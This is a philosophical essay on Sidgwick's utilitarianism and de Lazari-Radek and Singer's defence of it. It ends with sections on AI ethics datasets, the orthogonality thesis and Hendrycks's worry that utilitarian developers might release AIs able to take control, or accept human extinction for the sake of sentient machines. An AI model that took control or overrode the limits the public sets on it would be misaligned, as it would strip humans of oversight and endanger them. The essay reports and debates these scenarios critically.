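Sidgwick reaches the principle of benevolence by applying his reasoning about the moments of one life to different lives. Universal good consists of the goods of all individuals, just as one person's good on the whole consists of the goods of successive moments. He finds it self-evident that one individual's good is "of no more importance" than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. That point of view is the standpoint of someone who gives no extra weight to a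 life because it is his own. Sidgwick also finds it self-evident that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not only at some part of it. From these two intuitions he deduces that each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except when it is smaller, less certain or harder for us to bring about.

Sidgwick knows that this requires more than most people think they owe to strangers. He imagines asking a "plain man" whether it would be right to seek his own happiness if doing so were certain to deprive someone else of a greater happiness, with no gain to anybody else. He is confident that the man would say no without hesitating. Many people probably would say no if they pictured a large difference in happiness. It is less clear that they would if the choice were between 10 units of happiness for themselves and 11 for a stranger, but the principle applies to small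 differences too.

### From benevolence to utilitarianism

The rest of the argument is spread over several chapters. In outline, it runs like this:

1. From the point of view of the universe, each individual's good is equally important.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at a part of it.
3. So each person ought to give anyone else's good the same weight as an equal good of his own.
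4. Nothing is ultimately good except desirable consciousness, meaning conscious states that are worth having for their own sake.
5. Desirable consciousness is happiness, a surplus of pleasure over pain.
6. We can compare and add amounts of pleasure and pain, at least roughly.
7. No other self-evident principle, such as a duty to keep promises, limits the pursuit of the good.
8. So the right act is the one that produces the greatest happiness on the whole.

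Sidgwick concludes that happiness is the ultimate good by eliminating the alternatives. He rejects virtue because it is a disposition to do what is right or good, so using it to define "good" would be circular. Limiting ultimate good to conscious life leaves him with two candidates: happiness alone, or a good that includes certain relations between the mind and the world, such as knowing the truth. Sidgwick thinks that common sense favours happiness when people consider the alternatives fairly. He adds that anyone who accepts several ultimate goods has no standard for weighing them against each other.

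This is a reasonable case for hedonism, but hedonism is hardly self-evident. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review of Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's book of the same name, Schultz notes that the principles mention only "good", so hedonism is a further step. Skelton points out that Moore and Hastings Rashdall agreed that we should aim at good generally but denied that pleasure is the only good. Rashdall also counted virtue, intellectual activity and affection as goods. Because philosophers like these reject it, hedonism does badly on Sidgwick's test of agreement.

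Hurka finds the weakest point earlier, in the principle of benevolence, and Skelton makes a similar criticism. If the claim that we ought to aim at good generally means that doing good is one of our duties, nearly everyone accepts it, including Ross, but a promise might still bind us when breaking it would do slightly more good. If the claim means that we ought always to do whatever produces the most good, it leads towards utilitarianism, but Ross and many others reject it. People therefore agree with the principle only while it is vague, which is the same fault Sidgwick found in the rule about promises.

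Sidgwick could accept the weaker version and rely on his case against the other rules. If benevolence is the only principle about other people's good that passes the tests, nothing remains to compete with it. This is probably the best form of the argument. But the case for utilitarianism is then only as strong as his attack on common-sense morality, and duties like Ross's survive much of that attack.

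### Total and average happiness

Sidgwick follows Bentham in counting every creature that can feel pleasure and pain. He gives future people the same importance as living ones, apart from the greater uncertainty about how our acts will affect them. Our acts also affect how many people there will be, which raises a problem that he thought many utilitarians had overlooked.

Suppose a village could have 10 people with 10 units of happiness each, or 12 people with 9 each. The table adds two larger populations, assuming that every two extra people lower the average by one unit.

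| People | Happiness of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 12 | 9 | 108 | 9 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 112.5 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 6 | 108 | 6 |

Someone who wanted the highest average happiness would stop at 10 people. Sidgwick prefers 12, because the two newcomers enjoy 18 units between them while the original ten lose only 10. On his view the population should grow until total happiness, the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, is highest, which in this example happens at 15 people. If two outcomes have the same number of people and seem to contain the same total happiness, he prefers the more equal distribution. He expects such apparent ties to be fairly common because the estimates are rough.

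Derek Parfit later drew an implication from this view that he called the repugnant conclusion. A village of 600 people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.2 units each, has a total of 120, which is higher than any total in the table. Maximising the average has a different problem, since one person at 11 would be better than a million at 10. Hurka notes that it is not obvious whether utilitarians should maximise the total or the average. The principle of benevolence doesn't obviously settle the question, because it requires us to weigh one individual's good equally with another's, and it is unclear whether someone who will never exist has any good to weigh.

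### What makes an act right and what to tell people

Sidgwick admits that such exact calculations seem absurd when real estimates are so rough, but he wants utilitarians to keep the strict calculation in mind as a model. He also separates the criterion of right action from the decision procedure, and from people's motives, more carefully than Bentham or Mill did. Happiness can be what makes acts right even if people produce more of it by aiming at something else. A mother who looked after her child only because doing so promoted the general happiness would probably do it worse than one who simply loved the child. The same is true of egoism, since a person who is always thinking about his own pleasure tends to get less of it.

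Skelton explains that this makes Sidgwick's theory impartial in principle but often partial in practice. People may favour themselves, their families and their friends because doing so produces more happiness in the long run. The philosopher Bernard Williams accused Sidgwick of using utilitarianism to "justify the status quo". Skelton thinks the charge is overstated, because Sidgwick makes an exception for people struck by a sudden calamity they could not have foreseen. Sidgwick holds that we must help them up to the point where helping would do more harm to us or others than good. Common-sense morality clearly requires such a sacrifice only when the benefit is much larger than the loss.

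If the best procedure can differ from the criterion, the best procedure to teach in public may also differ from the one an informed person should follow. Sidgwick first considers exceptions that anyone may claim. A voter who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot can accept everyone else doing the same, because general distrust of such answers helps keep the ballot secret. Other exceptions are harmless only while they are rare, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. In these cases, it might be right for someone to break a useful rule, as long as others don't find out and copy him.

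Sidgwick thinks it is useful that most people reject the idea that secrecy can make a wrong act right. He therefore concludes that the idea "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He even allows that a utilitarian might want "the vulgar" to avoid the theory altogether, if they would calculate badly.

Schultz reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer apply this reasoning to charity. Suppose people ought to give away 30 per cent of their income, but only one in twenty would do so if asked, while half would give 5 per cent if asked for that instead. If incomes are equal and the rest give nothing, asking for 30 per cent raises 1.5 per cent of everyone's income, and asking for 5 per cent raises 2.5 per cent. A utilitarian should then ask for 5 per cent in public and praise those who give it, while believing that they ought to give more.

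Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind a small group who know the real theory and manage everyone else with rules they regard as useful fictions. Such a system might produce much happiness, but the people under it have no chance to examine the real reasons for their rules or to reject them. It also conflicts with the views of Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, who expected moral principles to be ones that people could publicly acknowledge.

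Sidgwick thought that secrecy would rarely be justified, that concealment damages a person's own habits of truthfulness, and that the problem would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians. He also argued that people already accept something similar about rebellion. They think it is sometimes right, but that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders of failed rebellions, since otherwise there would be too many without good cause. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that we can have good reason to accept a theory that judges acts by their consequences even while we disapprove of some of its implications.

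That is a fair defence of an occasional secret act. A utilitarian can also argue against rule by a secretive elite on the grounds that people who hide their reasoning lose the critics who might catch their mistakes, and Sidgwick himself insists that calculations of happiness are very uncertain. But if secrecy did produce more happiness, it would be right by utilitarian standards, and Williams's objection would still stand.

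### The dualism of practical reason

The argument so far has assumed someone willing to aim at the general good. An egoist is unwilling to do this, and in his concluding chapter Sidgwick asks whether reason can show that the egoist is wrong.

Suppose an act would reduce a woman's happiness by 10 units and increase other people's by 15. Benevolence requires the act, because total happiness rises by 5. Egoism forbids it, because she ends up 10 units worse off. If other people's gratitude gives her back 4 units and her own sympathy 3, her loss falls to 3, but egoism still forbids the act. Sidgwick adds that social rewards and penalties tend to fail in the same cases as the law, since a secret crime escapes both public disapproval and punishment.

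Sidgwick thinks he can argue with an egoist who claims that his own happiness is part of the universal good, because that egoist must then admit that other people's happiness is just as good. A careful egoist will instead say only that his own happiness is what he has reason to seek. Sidgwick finds this position rational too, because the difference between one person and another seems to him real and fundamental. He thinks each person has a concern with how his own life goes that he doesn't have with anyone else's.

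This goes further than the principle of prudence as he first stated it. Schultz observes that refusing to favour the present over the future does not make anyone an egoist, and that utilitarians also refuse. Hurka argues that Sidgwick must also have meant prudence as a positive instruction to seek one's own greatest good, since otherwise benevolence would have nothing to conflict with.

Sidgwick was left with two principles that both seemed self-evident but required opposite actions in cases like the woman's. He called this the dualism of practical reason. By his own test of consistency, a conflict between two intuitions proves that at least one of them contains an error. But the test does not identify which one, and he had no more basic principle for deciding between them.

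A God who rewarded duty and punished wrongdoing would remove the practical conflict. If the woman could count on a reward worth more than 10 units, she should act according to both egoism and benevolence. But Sidgwick found in himself no intuition that duty will be rewarded, only a desire that it should be, and he remarked that a large proportion of human desires are disappointed. He wondered whether we might assume such a reward because ethics would be incoherent without it, as people may accept some beliefs about nature because the rest of their knowledge depends on them. He left that question to general philosophy. According to Schultz, he also devoted much of his life to parapsychological research, hoping for evidence that would support a more rational form of religion.

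Sidgwick did not think that people should give up morality if no solution could be found. Duty and self-interest usually agree, and sympathy and upbringing would still move people to do their duty. But where the two conflict, practical reason, "being divided against itself", would no longer move anyone either way, and the stronger non-rational impulse would win. Sidgwick had wanted to find out what it is rational to do, but he had no answer for the cases where people most need one. Skelton quotes him as concluding that the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was "foredoomed to inevitable failure".

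Sidgwick declined to investigate where moral intuitions come from, because nobody had shown that the causes of his basic principles tended to make them false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer later tried to end the dualism by arguing that the intuition behind egoism does have such causes.

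## De Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence of Sidgwick, and what AI writers take from it

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek teaches philosophy at the University of Łódź, and Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, is an emeritus professor at Princeton. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), they argued that Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and benevolence can be resolved in favour of impartiality. They developed the argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which defends most of Sidgwick's theory. As Schultz points out, this meant that Singer gave up his earlier view that a person's good consists in getting what he or she wants.

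### The debunking argument

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street challenged moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Natural selection has shaped what people value. Crisp (2025) explains in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from the 2012 paper, that this leaves realists with two options. They can say that evolution had no tendency to favour true moral beliefs, in which case most of our moral beliefs lack justification. Or they can say that it did, but then they have to explain how true moral beliefs helped anyone to survive. It seems simpler to suppose that people with certain attitudes left more descendants.

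Charles Darwin had already suggested that if human beings had evolved to live like bees, mothers would think it right to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on particular moral rules, but not on a principle as abstract as utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer turn his reply into an argument:

1. If natural selection would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, we have less reason to trust that belief.
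2. Natural selection would have produced the belief that we have special reasons to look after ourselves and our relatives.
3. It would not have produced a belief in universal benevolence, because people who make sacrifices for strangers tend to leave fewer descendants.
4. People can still come to believe in universal benevolence by reasoning.
5. So when self-interest and benevolence conflict, benevolence is more trustworthy, and all reasons for action are impartial.

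The fourth step depends on how reason evolved. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve practical problems, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that creatures that can reason may be unable to avoid discovering some truths that don't help them survive. Advanced physics is one example, and they think universal benevolence could be another. This argument works only if evolution could not have given us the useful parts of reason without the rest. Schultz quotes their admission that reason may instead have evolved piecemeal, since mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain. If so, they say, their argument fails.

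They also add a test to Sidgwick's tests for a self-evident principle. An intuition can be as reliable as possible only if it can't plausibly be explained as the product of a process that does not track the truth. An intuition that fails may still be true, but it is less reliable.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism to show that careful thinkers agree on benevolence. Crisp objects that most of these traditions tie what people owe each other to social roles or to returning favours, which is far from utilitarianism. An egoist could equally point out that the same traditions regard some self-love as reasonable.

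Step 1 may also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains why we favour our children, because animals that are indifferent to pain tend to die young. If the explanation discredits the belief, a hedonist who accepts benevolence has nothing left to weigh. The hedonist can answer that anyone in pain knows directly that it is bad. But then a belief that evolution explains can still be convincing enough to keep, and an egoist can argue that this is true of his concern for his own life.

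### Relatives, strangers and a shipwreck

In 2016 the journal *Etica & Politica* published a symposium on the book. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) replied to their critics, including Crisp, Brad Hooker and Derek Parfit.

Crisp objected that evolution doesn't predict egoism either, but something closer to kin altruism, a concern for relatives that depends on how many genes they share with us. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die to save one brother, but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers share half their genes on average and first cousins an eighth, so saving two brothers or eight cousins would preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose. Saving a third brother or a ninth cousin as well would preserve more. An egoist who didn't care about his brothers wouldn't die for any number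 of them. Crisp concluded that egoism and universal benevolence resist debunking equally well, because natural selection favours neither.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that evolution would not select for egoism as such, but they deny that the two principles are equally far from what it would select for. A man who saves himself at his brothers' expense can still have children or help other relatives, so it is often hard to say whether saving himself or saving them would be better for his genes. Making a sacrifice for a stranger who will never return the favour is almost always worse for one's genes than not making it. They also expect evolution to have produced concern for members of one's own small group, typically up to about 200 individuals, but none for outsiders.

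Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, imagines Jack, who is too old to have more children and can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Under egoism, Jack should help himself, but natural selection would favour helping his daughter, who can still pass on his genes. Under common-sense morality, he should help his mother if she would benefit much more than the others. So Hooker thinks that evolution explains neither egoism nor all of common-sense morality. He adds that evolutionary explanations are comparative. Selection favours egoists over people who make sacrifices for strangers, but it should also favour people who make sacrifices for their descendants over egoists.

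Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that helping the mother in this case follows from universal benevolence, which always prefers a large benefit to a small one. That deals with the example, but not with the comparison. Their argument seems to work better against partiality than against egoism. Evolution can explain why it seems obvious to Jack that he and his family have a special claim on him, but not the theory that his own happiness is the only thing he has reason to pursue. Still, an egoist who loses the special claim has lost his starting point.

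The belief in benevolence may have a suspicious origin too. Hooker suggests that it could have spread because people associated it with a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge that a belief is not true merely because evolution can't explain it.

Crisp also points out that evolution explains our ability to do arithmetic, yet nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 because of this. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that false beliefs about arithmetic would not have helped our ancestors survive, whereas false moral beliefs could have. This is a good answer, but they still describe their case against egoism as "persuasive but not decisive".

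Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting reasons*, thought that impartial and self-interested reasons both carry weight, and that there are only imprecise truths about which are stronger. In his example, you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live longer from a shipwreck. If you would live another 30 years and the stranger another 35, saving yourself makes the outcome only five years worse. He thought you would then have a weak moral reason to save the stranger and a strong self-interested reason to save yourself, and that you would have sufficient reason to save yourself even if act utilitarians are right that doing so is wrong.

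Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject this way of describing the choice. Considered impartially, the stranger's reason to hope for rescue is stronger than yours, because 35 years of life are at stake for her and 30 for you. Your reason looks stronger only from your own standpoint. Parfit had pointed out to them that this is the standpoint you actually have, but they still think the impartial standpoint is more likely to be rational. One of their two arguments for this is the debunking argument. The other came from Parfit himself, who once argued that if when a pain occurs makes no difference to how bad it is, an egoist needs to explain why it should matter who feels it. They think the only support for the other side is an appeal to intuitions that they have already tried to debunk.

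But by their own account, debunking an intuition only makes it less reliable. The intuition that you may save your own life when the stranger would gain only slightly more is among the strongest and most widespread moral intuitions, so it might outweigh their two arguments even after it has been debunked.

Their view also has an odd consequence for choices that affect nobody else. Hooker had said that it can't be morally wrong to choose the flavour of sorbet you like less. Singer and de Lazari-Radek think it is wrong, though "not very wrong, of course", because it brings less pleasure into the world.

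By 2025 Crisp had moved towards their view. He asks us to imagine two planets. On one, rational beings give up well-being for no reason, and on the other they sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to the fact that it is theirs. He now finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. He also thinks egoism depends on the idea of a self that lasts through time, which he has come to doubt. But the principle he calls undeniable is only that there is a reason to produce the most happiness when other things are equal. Ross could accept that too, since it allows rights and promises to outweigh happiness.

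### A dataset that ranks pleasures

AI researchers have used de Lazari-Radek and Singer's work for something much simpler, a definition of utilitarianism. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests how well language models predict ordinary moral judgements. It covers justice, duties, virtues, common-sense morality and utilitarianism. The utilitarianism task takes its definition from de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Utilitarianism: A Very Short Introduction* (2017) and does not use their debunking argument. The paper also directly cites Bentham on pleasure and pain, Mill on rewarding people to encourage good behaviour, and Sidgwick on treating similar cases alike.

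Hendrycks and colleagues quote a definition of utilitarianism on which we should aim at a world where "every individual has the highest possible level of well-being". This does not cover the hard cases, in which one person can have more only if somebody else has less. They come closer to the classical theory when they explain it to computer scientists as maximising the expected sum of everyone's utility functions.

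The task is narrower than either description. Online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the perspective of a typical American. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs. In one pair, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. In another, a mother who insists on text messages during a first date ranks above one who insists on coming along.

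The model gives each scenario *s* a number U(*s*). The researchers trained it with a ranking method that Christopher Burges and colleagues published in 2005, in which the penalty for each pair is

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and s₁ is the scenario that people ranked as more pleasant. If the model gives the apple 2 and the detergent 0, the penalty is about 0.13. If it gives them the opposite scores, the penalty is about 2.13. The best model in 2020 ordered 81.9 per cent of the standard test pairs correctly, and 67.4 per cent of a harder set, where guessing would get 50 per cent right. Language models have improved enormously since then, so what the task measures matters more now than those scores.

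This penalty trains the model so that the gap between two scenarios' scores reflects how likely one is to be ranked above the other, rather than how much more pleasant it is. Nearly everyone would rather find two coins than one and would rather lose a coin than a leg, so the model could learn equally large gaps for both pairs. The votes of Mill's competent judges had the same limitation, but Mill required the judges to have experienced both pleasures, and presumably few of the workers had experienced scenarios such as eating detergent.

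The model also predicts pleasantness for one typical person and doesn't add it up across people. The Andersons' program Jeremy added up ratings for everyone affected, but its user had to supply them. Combining the two would be closer to Bentham's procedure, though still without a unit of pleasure.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the utilitarian task to stand alone. They thought it would be simplistic to base machine ethics on one theory, and they suggested that other theories could provide quick rules of thumb when the utilitarian calculation is too difficult. Mill gave much the same role to his secondary principles.

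### Would a more intelligent machine be more impartial?

Even if reasoning leads people to universal benevolence, many AI safety researchers would not expect a machine that reasons better than people to get there too. This is because they accept the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 defence of this idea. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that is brilliant at making paperclips and has no other goal.

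The disagreement is partly about words. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means skill at achieving any goal. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use "reason" more broadly, and Schultz reports that they include the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions and recognise self-evident moral truths. The paperclip machine reasons badly by that standard, but it would be just as dangerous.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that judging an act to be right brings with it some desire to do it. But they distinguish normative reasons, which apply whatever a person wants, from motivating reasons, which require a desire. A machine might work out that the principle of universal benevolence is true and have no desire to act on it. Whether it had that desire would depend on how people built and trained it, so developers can't rely on moral knowledge to make a machine safe, even if the argument for benevolence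 is sound.

If a language model endorsed universal benevolence, that would not be much evidence for the principle either. These models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to give answers that people approve of. A model trained this way might endorse benevolence whether or not the principle is true, so its opinion would fail the test that de Lazari-Radek and Singer added to Sidgwick's.

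### Would impartiality favour replacing humans?

Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the ETHICS paper, has since argued in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines. His target is total utilitarianism, the version Sidgwick held. On this view, if AIs became sentient, their pleasure would count as much as ours. If they could also get more pleasure from the same resources than humans could, total well-being would be highest when they had all the resources and humans had none. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster.

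Classical utilitarians have to count the experiences of any being that can feel pleasure or pain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that if insects, pigs or human beings feel pleasure or pain, their experiences have value in themselves. Whether a particular kind of being has such feelings is an empirical question, and nothing in this reasoning excludes machines.

Hendrycks discusses a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which these AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and each produces 1 unit of well-being in humans or 1,000 in AIs. Giving everything to the AIs produces 10,000,000 units of well-being. Keeping one unit of resources for humans produces 9,999,001, a loss of about 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian could therefore protect humanity with very little loss of well-being, but Hendrycks finds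 it alarming that the total would still be higher without us.

He doesn't claim that people at AI companies want humans to die out, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs, for example, utilitarian developers might release AIs capable of taking control because they saw the limits as too great a loss of future well-being. He quotes the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. That proposal assumes that such AIs would also act on the right answers, which the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to doubt.

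Hendrycks has less evidence about how common these views are. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than we are. This is one person's estimate, and the people it describes need not be utilitarians. Williams (2026) makes a related charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

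One commenter replied to Hendrycks in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no well-being or might suffer. Doubt about whether AIs feel anything does not justify this preference by itself. In the example above, even a 1 per cent chance that AIs feel pleasure makes a unit of resources worth 10 if they have it and 1 if we do. The possibility of suffering matters more, because an equal chance of equally intense misery would reduce the expected value to zero. A utilitarian can also argue for waiting, because human extinction is irreversible. If humans survive, they can find out whether machines have feelings before making billions of them.

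Another commenter noted that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals, which might not include anyone's well-being. A utilitarian who wanted happy machines to inherit the world would still have to solve the alignment problem first.

The first commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality simply because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument would strengthen this reply, because we should expect natural selection to produce a preference for our own kind. Hendrycks instead proposes eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those with whom we have closer connections. It resembles kin altruism, with connections in place of shared genes, so it is open to the same suspicion. According to one commenter, the paper on eigenism gives a family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight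 of all strangers from different cultures combined.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a weaker answer to Hendrycks's worry about very large populations. Replying to Parfit's repugnant conclusion in a passage Schultz quotes, they suggest that our intuitions can't cope with such large numbers of people, and that it is reasonable not to be troubled by strange conclusions with little application to the real world. If developers could create sentient AIs by the billion, conclusions about enormous populations would matter in practice, and utilitarians would need a better reason to set them aside.
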